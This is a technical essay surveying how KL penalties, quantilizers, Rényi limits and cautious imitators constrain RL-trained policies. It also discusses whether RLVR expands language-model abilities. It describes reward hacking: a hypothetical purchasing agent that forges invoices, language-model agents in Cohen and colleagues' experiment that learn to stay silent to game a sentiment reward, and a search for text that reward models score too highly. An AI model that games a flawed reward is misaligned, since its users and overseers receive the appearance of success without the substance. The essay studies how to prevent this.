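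The expected amount of any kind of harm therefore rises by at most the same factor. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

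The table compares three restraints on the purchasing agent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a relative entropy of at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 from π0, so the KL limit in the table uses that figure.

| Probability of forgery under π0 | With a KL penalty, β = 1 | Most that a KL limit of 2.30 allows | With a quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | almost 100% | 43% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | almost 100% | 20% | 0.001% |
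| 10⁻⁹ | almost 100% | 13% | 0.000001% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three keep out an action that the reference policy excludes. If the action is merely rare under the reference policy, only the quantilizer limits it in proportion to its rarity, and that limit doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

The limit weakens when the agent quantilizes one decision at a time. If a harmful plan needs ten particular actions in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step can make the plan 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

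Carey also shows that the guarantee on a quantilizer's losses assumes hidden effects are never positive. Suppose true performance is the reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out, and the people who demonstrate the task lose k on average through that hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q through it. But suppose the demonstrators take each of two actions half the time, and one has a hidden loss of 1,000 while the other has a hidden gain of 1,000. Then k is zero. If the first action has the higher reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000. When hidden effects can be large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

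Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using neural networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the agent earned reward for moving a car to the right, but the real aim was to reach a finish line. In all three tasks, ordinary reward maximisers scored well on the stated reward but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

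### Caution about untried actions

Carey shows that if a policy has any positive probability of taking an action that the demonstrators never take, its true performance has no lower limit, because the demonstrations give no information about the action's hidden part. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes precise how KL anchoring reflects the same caution.

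They rewrite the penalty as a game against an imaginary second player who can reduce the reward for each action a by Δ(a):

E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0) = minimum of E_π[r − Δ] over all Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The identity follows from Dupuis and Mao's starting formula, in which KL(π||π0) is the least upper bound of E_π[g] − ln E_π0[exp(g)] over functions g. Adding a constant to g doesn't change this expression, so we can always choose g so that the logarithm is zero. Setting g = Δ/β then gives the condition on Δ.

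The worst reduction in reward is Δ(a) = β ln(π(a)/π0(a)). For the purchasing agent at β = 1, the second player raises the reward for paying the listed price by 0.16 and lowers the reward for asking for a discount by 0.84. Both actions then have a reward of 1.16, which equals β ln Z, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

For an action that π0 never takes, exp(Δ/β) has weight zero in the condition. The second player can therefore reduce that action's reward by any amount without violating the condition, so an anchored agent behaves as if every action its reference policy never takes might be disastrous.

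This mirrors the problem with reference models. The robust calculation depends on losses through E_P[exp(L/θ)], so losses of any size have no effect where P is zero. The condition on the second player depends on reductions through E_π0[exp(Δ/β)], so the second player can make reductions of any size where π0 is zero.

It also explains why anchoring protects so little against a rare action. If π0 forges one invoice in a billion, the condition limits the reduction for forgery to β ln(10⁹), or 20.7 at β = 1. Forgery is still worth at least 79, far more than either honest action.

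The game guarantees that if the true reward equals r − Δ for some Δ that satisfies the condition, the trained policy's true expected reward is at least 1.16. Because the exponential function is convex, the condition holds only if the average of Δ under π0 is zero or less. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a proxy that overstates the reference policy's expected reward. If the proxy overstates every reward by 1, for example, the trained policy's true expected reward is only 0.23.

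In a small simulated maze, Brekelmans and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the second player's choice most harmful to the agent was to lower the reward for moving to the goal and raise it for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protected the agent against larger reductions in reward but lowered the guaranteed value.

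### Exact zeros are uncommon

A language model turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, so no word gets a probability of exactly zero unless the computer rounds it down or someone deliberately cuts off the unlikely words. A robot controller that picks movements from a normal distribution also gives every movement a positive density. Anchoring a policy to either kind of reference penalizes some actions heavily but excludes none.

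In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) steer a finished policy towards a new goal without retraining it. They raise its probabilities to a power α, multiply them by a second policy's probabilities raised to the power 1 − α, and rescale the results to sum to one. If there are finitely many actions and α is positive, any action the finished policy rules out still has zero probability.

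In Hossain and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking and hopping robots, however, both policies are normal distributions, so neither rules out any action. The anchor still helped when they made the second policy noisy or random. The combination stayed close to the finished policy, while the second policy alone failed badly.

Designers can also build a policy that cannot take actions the reference policy rules out. *ReFORM* uses a model that imitates recorded behaviour by turning random noise from inside a ball into actions. Training then changes how the agent picks the noise but keeps the noise inside the ball, so the agent can only produce actions that the imitation model could have produced. However, the range of actions this model can produce only approximately matches the range in the recorded behaviour.

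### Allowed actions with new consequences

An anchor restricts the agent's actions, but the designers mostly care about their outcomes. If the environment stays the same, the anchor restricts outcomes too. The probability of any sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. If that product is zero under π0, it is also zero under π, so π cannot reach a state in any finite number of steps if π0 can never reach it.

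An action that π0 often takes can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice from a familiar supplier, but a thief has taken over the supplier's bank account. The penalty for this payment is close to zero because π0 routinely pays familiar suppliers.

Small changes in behaviour can also add up to a large change in where the agent ends up. For example, a delivery robot might move one step left or right each second. The reference policy picks each direction half the time, and the trained policy goes right 60% of the time. The relative entropy is only 0.02 per step. After 100 steps, the reference policy has ended up 20 or more steps to the right in 2.8% of runs, and the trained policy in 54%. If there is a busy road 20 steps to the right, an anchor that allows only a small change at each step still permits a serious increase in risk.

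Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend anchoring the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions the agent encounters over time. They compared this with ordinary action-level anchoring in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human judgements. Anchoring the occupancy measure gave better true performance in every setting. In some settings, designers struggled to find a strength of action-level anchoring that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement on the reference.

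Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer chi-square to relative entropy. They prove that chi-square anchoring gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward if the proxy correlates with the true reward in the states and actions the reference policy encounters. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the anchor has to be. Their version of chi-square also still rules out anything the reference policy never does. They have to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, which adds another source of error.

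### When the reference is an imitation

Designers rarely have the trusted policy, so they train a model to imitate trusted people from records of what those people did. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a new policy close to this imitation may barely limit how far it departs from what the trusted people would do.

In their simplest example, a trusted coin never lands heads. An imitation of it lands heads 1% of the time, and the trained coin copies the imitation exactly. The relative entropy of the trusted coin from the imitation is 0.01, so by the usual standard the imitation is excellent. The trained coin's relative entropy from the imitation is zero, but its relative entropy from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes lands heads. Unlike ordinary distances, relative entropy does not obey a triangle inequality,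 under which two points close to a third must be close to each other.

The imitation's error matters because training for reward can exploit it. A purchasing model trained on the records of honest employees might still give forgery a tiny probability, since no finite record proves that they would never do it. An agent trained to maximize reward can then increase that probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Their idealised imitator weighs every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and favours those with short programs. One such explanation is that the employees behave as recorded until the first day it snows, and from then on do whatever maximises the agent's reward. This is an absurd account of people, but if it never snowed during the recording, no observation contradicts it.

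The absurd explanation needs a slightly longer program than the sensible one. If the extra instructions took 30 bits, the absurd explanation would keep at least about a billionth of the sensible one's weight. Once it snows, an agent could follow the reward-maximising plan for the rest of its life with a total relative entropy of roughly 30 × ln 2 ≈ 21. The theorem gives a general bound of this form, which depends on how simply one can describe the reward, the new event and one further number. The bound does not depend directly on the length of the agent's life or the amount of training data.

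More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model rather than an idealised imitator. They used Mixtral, an open language model that imitates text, both as the reference policy and to play a student in a conversation. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Instead of a penalty, the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (the natural-logarithm units used throughout) for its total relative entropy over each conversation.

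The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of their KL budget to establish the silence in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so the agents could continue with little further divergence from it.

With a relative-entropy budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show any behaviour that the reference model shows in at least one conversation in 22,026, since ln 22,026 ≈ 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of the human conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the reference model but moved more than 10 nats from the people that model imitates.

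They asked another language model, GPT-3.5, to compare pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained reference above the agent with a budget of 10 in 84.7% of pairs, and above the agent with a budget of 20 in 88.7%. It rated the agent with the smaller budget above the one with the larger in 82.3%. Making conversations longer with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with a budget of 10, and more frequent with a budget of 20, so a small relative entropy per word gives little protection.

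A teacher who says nothing is a poor result but not a catastrophe, and the experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent used its budget to switch a real model into a simple, unusual pattern. The theorem also requires that high-reward plans in general be simple enough for this to work, which the experiment does not show.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one. The cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator stops and asks a person what to do.

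Suppose one account of the employees gives the three purchasing actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and another gives them 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. The cautious imitator takes the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.85, 0.10 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 5% of the time. It never commits forgery if even one plausible account gives forgery a probability of 0.

If the true account is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given relative entropy of the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. This fixes the failure in the coin example. The true account is in the set with high probability if the set is large enough. The probability of asking for help also shrinks towards zero, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

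Nobody could run this imitator when Cohen and colleagues described it, because it considers every computable account. They suggest training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. Models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and if they all give forgery a small positive probability, the lowest of those probabilities is still positive.

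Cohen and colleagues still prefer relative entropy to total variation. They prove that the only actions an agent under a total variation limit takes more often than its reference are those that maximise the flawed reward. With a limit of 0.05, the purchasing agent could forge 5% of its invoices even if π0 copied honest employees perfectly.

### When the reward is wrong by a lot

Even with a perfect reference, rare actions with huge mistaken rewards remain a danger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward that equals true usefulness plus an error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) If the error has a heavy tail under π0, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the reference. This happens for the same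 reason that the worst case is infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

These policies take only actions that π0 already takes, so the exclusion does not stop them. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true usefulness grow without limit if the error and the true usefulness are independent, both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, on 30,000 sequences of random words and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but one model's scores on random words were ambiguous.

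Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that one of the reward models would wrongly score very highly. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the reference was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same relative entropy, an agent could gain far more reward in other ways. This is good evidence that those two reward models were not vulnerable to the catastrophic version of the problem. But Kwa and colleagues expect that errors and usefulness are not independent in practice, and warn that later reward models could have heavier tails.

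Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of an order above 1 caps the expected proxy reward for a class of heavy tails lighter than power laws. In the purchasing example, where π0 forges one invoice in a billion, an order-2 limit of 2.30 keeps forgery to at most 0.01%, while the KL limit allows 13%.

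The best policy at order 2 also has a different form. The agent multiplies π0(a) by the amount by which the reward exceeds some threshold, and drops actions whose reward is below it. If the threshold is no higher than 1, the multiplier for a reward of 100 is at most about a hundred times the multiplier for a reward of 2, instead of e^98 times.

They tested this by training a small language model on a proxy reward with artificially heavy tails. In one version they raised each score to the eighth power, which turned a score of 3 into 6,561 but kept the ranking of responses the same. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under KL anchoring, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its reference, but the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's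 scores typically rose and levelled off.

Zhang, Li and colleagues do not suggest that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails, so the experiment shows what would happen if those models did. Their theorem also puts an upper bound only on the proxy reward, so a policy can stay below that bound and still be less useful than its reference.

They reach a similar result for a simpler method, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the best. No response can become more than n times as likely as under π0, so the method has the same kind of limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

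Designers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with a pessimistic one, trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Anchored policies did much better than unanchored ones with the ordinary model, but the unanchored policy did better with the pessimistic model, even though it ended up far from its reference in relative entropy.

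This fits the second player's role in KL anchoring. The penalty is itself a form of pessimism about reward, but it depends only on how often the reference takes an action, whereas a trained reward model can also take account of what the action is. Without an anchor, though, actions the reference never takes are no longer ruled out, so the policy avoids forgery only if the reward model scores it badly, even when honest employees never forge anything.

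## Can an anchored policy learn actions its reference never takes?

Anchoring stops the purchasing agent from forging invoices because its reference policy π0 never forges one. For the same reason, it stops the agent from learning honest methods that π0 never uses. Suppose combining two departments' orders would save the company money and earn a reward of 5, but π0 never combines orders. The trained agent then never combines them either, however large the saving.

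Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove the extreme case for language models, in which the reference never answers some question correctly. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. No policy with finite relative entropy from the reference ever answers that question correctly either, so all such policies earn zero reward and differ only in the penalty, which is smallest for the reference itself. The best anchored policy is therefore the reference, and training cannot improve on it. The result applies to each question separately and assumes that the reference stays fixed.

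Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, doesn't help either. Matrenok and colleagues show that it has the same optimum as ordinary training with a penalty that is weaker on hard questions and stronger on easy ones. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference answers a question correctly once in a million attempts. The best policy for a single attempt is then right 2.2% of the time, and the best policy for four attempts is right on 31% of its attempts, but both figures are zero if the reference is never right.

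### When the zeros are physical limits

Control engineers used the same restriction earlier, to their advantage. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a controller that directly chooses the probabilities of a system's next state. The controller is penalized by the relative entropy between those probabilities and the system's "passive dynamics", which describe how the system moves without control. Todorov requires the controller to give probability zero to every transition that has probability zero under the passive dynamics.

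Barring the controller from moves that have zero probability under the passive dynamics keeps the relative entropy well defined and prevents the controller from jumping straight to its goal or making a physically impossible move. Among the remaining moves, the best controller multiplies each passive probability by exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from the next state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In Todorov's simplest example, the passive dynamics are a fair coin and heads has a cost of 1. The best controller reduces the chance of heads from 50% to 27%. If the passive coin always landed heads, the controller could not change the outcome.

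The restriction is right as long as the passive dynamics include every move the machine can make. But a reference policy's zeros often come from habit. If the employees never combine orders because nobody has thought of it, the anchor rules out combining them just as it would rule out a physically impossible move.

### Possible in principle, out of reach in practice

Language models seldom give any token (a word or part of a word) zero probability, so the exact result rarely applies to them. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a model's exact support, which is every answer with positive probability, from the answers it can reach in practice. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, gives positive probability to a correct proof of any provable theorem if the proof is short enough for it to write, but nobody could draw enough samples to find most of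 those proofs.

Sampling rules can also reintroduce probabilities of exactly zero. Under top-p sampling, the model chooses only from the smallest group of most likely next tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 95% in their tests, so the model could never choose a token outside that group.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, measured how often a written solution goes outside a model's most likely choices. They took 1,000 mathematics problems with known solutions, showed a 7-billion-parameter model each solution up to some point, and checked how it ranked the next token. The correct token was the model's first choice 83.8% of the time and among its first eight 97.5% of the time. If misses were independent, only about 8% of 100-token solutions would stay within the first eight choices throughout. The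 model might still reach the same answer in different words, so this calculation overstates how many problems are out of reach.

Training can reinforce a success only if one appears among the samples, and a success with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to appear. The table compares the best anchored policy at β = 0.04 with the reference's chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

| Chance that the reference succeeds | Chance that the best anchored policy succeeds | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
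|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | almost 100% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.6% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty would allow the policy to master a task that the reference completes once in a billion attempts, but the policy would almost certainly never produce the success it needs to learn from during training. Removing the penalty would not change the last column.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training on a stored set of the reference's answers. More passes over the set can fit those answers better, but they can't add answers the set doesn't contain.

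### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues tested how far reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, extends the range of questions a model can solve. They drew the same number of answers to each question from the model before training (the base model) and after it, and counted a question as solved if at least one answer passed the check. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers from each model per mathematics question, and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in science, coding, language, logic and factual knowledge.

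| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, and new questions make up at most 2% of what each trained model solves. The share is higher in some areas, for example 3.6% outside mathematics for ProRL-1.5B-v2.

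The 2% figure understates the gains because the base models had already solved most of the questions. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. After training, the model solved 48 (5.7%) of the questions the base model had failed, and failed on 175 (6.8%) of those it had solved. This is still a net loss, but the two rates are much closer than the counts.

Training did make the models far more reliable on the first attempt. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the original and trained models both solved every puzzle, so training added none to those the model could solve.

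The counts have two weaknesses. First, failing 8,192 times doesn't prove that success is impossible, since the usual 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is still about 0.037%. Second, a checker that looks only at the final answer can accept a lucky guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guessed at random would almost certainly hit it within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can matter when they draw so many answers.

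Base models would probably benefit more from lucky guesses, because their answers are more varied. Across five mathematics sets, ProRL's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The base model may therefore have answered some of the "lost" questions correctly by luck.

### Why training loses questions

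The penalty itself does not explain the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal anchored policy multiplies the reference's probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor of at least one. It is therefore at least as likely as the reference to solve the question, however many attempts each gets.

Losses also occur without a penalty. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training with DAPO, which omits the penalty. On one set of olympiad problems, the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two other sets, it solved slightly more questions partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end.

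Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. Raising the probability of one correct solution lowers the probability of everything else, including other correct solutions. When training then penalises a mistake, the freed probability goes mostly to tokens that are already likely. A rare correct solution therefore becomes rarer, until it stops appearing among the samples and earns no reward that could restore it.

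When the model makes a mistake, their remedy moves probability back towards the reference's eight most likely tokens, excluding the mistaken one. Standard training typically lowers the success rate over many attempts, and in their mathematics tests the remedy recovered between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points of that loss. It helps preserve what the reference could already do, and it is designed to steer the model away from anything outside the reference's most likely choices.

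### The case for expansion

ProRL argues that training can add abilities, especially in areas where the base model was weak. It considers failure to add them typical of specialised areas, such as mathematics, where base models have already been trained heavily. *The Invisible Leash?* shares four authors with ProRL, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest.

Wu and colleagues' own data give this view some support. On BoxNet, a planning task, the base model solved 34.5% of problems within 16,384 attempts, and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 49.2%. ProRL had passed 34.5% after 1,024 attempts.

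Another apparent expansion depends heavily on the number of attempts. On puzzles that involve colouring a 20-point graph, the base model never succeeded on its first attempt, while ProRL succeeded 88% of the time and solved every puzzle within eight attempts. The base model solved 41% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. A researcher who stopped at 1,024 would have concluded that most of these were puzzles the model could not solve before training.

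Some of the apparent new ability is also better formatting. ProRL's training included puzzles from the same collection, so it usually answered in the format the checker expected, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats before counting successes, which should have removed much of this advantage.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training could produce solutions the base model lacked by improving small steps it can already perform some of the time, which the model then combines. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. Training has made the solution far more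 likely without raising any probability from zero.

This is also the best argument for choosing the order of training problems carefully. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can teach a model to solve problems its base model cannot. It points out that standard training fails where new methods are most needed, because a problem the model never solves provides no reward to learn from. It also proposes a reasonable test, which is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model failed to solve in the same large number of attempts.

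Recent evidence on the other side is not decisive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Its evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model, whose success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points on a single attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% over 64 attempts. That fall amounts to one problem in thirty, too little to support such a general claim.

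### Loosening the anchor

The simplest change is to drop the penalty. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *GUI-Libra* that recent work on RLVR often does this, but they found that a moderate penalty helped agents that operate websites and phone apps. Several actions may be correct at each step, but the training data mark only the demonstrator's action as correct. This makes the reward unreliable, and staying near the reference limits the damage.

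ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Shu and colleagues explain that this can help when successes are rare, because each round makes them more common and so gives the next round more of them to learn from. With a fixed penalty coefficient β, two rounds of ideal training have the same effect as one round with β halved. But if the original reference gives an action zero probability, every later reference in this ideal process does too.

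Resets also weaken the anchor's protection against rare, harmful actions. In the earlier example, π0 forged one invoice in a billion, and a penalty of β = 10 held forgery to 0.002%. If the designers then make the trained policy the new reference and train again, forgery rises to 28%. After a third round, it is almost certain. Each round looks like a small change from the one before, so designers who reset the reference should also keep measuring the policy's distance from π0.

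Supervised training on worked solutions avoids the sampling problem, because the model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Wu and colleagues compared it with DAPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and dataset. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics sets, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, one of the six sets, the DAPO model solved more than the supervised model with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%). With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. New examples can therefore broaden what a model can do, if somebody already has the solutions.

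Designers can also reverse the order of the policies in the penalty and use KL(π0||π), which researchers in this field call forward KL. Like the reversed KL used earlier for models, it can stay finite when π takes actions that π0 never takes. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that several recent methods for fine-tuning models use it.

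With a forward-KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal purchasing agent would combine orders 74% of the time if forgery were impossible. If forgery is possible and has a reward of 100, the optimal agent forges 99% of its invoices. The forward-KL penalty allows both useful and harmful new actions, and only the reward distinguishes between them.

Zhao and colleagues point out that records of what π0 did contain no examples of actions outside π0's support, so an agent that learns only from these records can't tell whether those actions are any good unless the analyst assumes some connection with the recorded ones. Limiting the agent to actions that π0 takes solves this problem, but it also restores the exclusion that forward KL had removed.

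### New theorems

By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that nobody had proved before. This is strong evidence of what trained models can do, but it doesn't show whether their base models could have found the same proofs by sampling. Suppose a proof depends on 100 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would find the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so sampling would never find it in practice. Another proof might need only a few thousand attempts, and a reader couldn't tell the two apart from the finished proofs. To find out, a researcher would have to sample many attempts from the base model and check them. Even if every attempt failed, that would only put an upper limit on the base model's chance of success.
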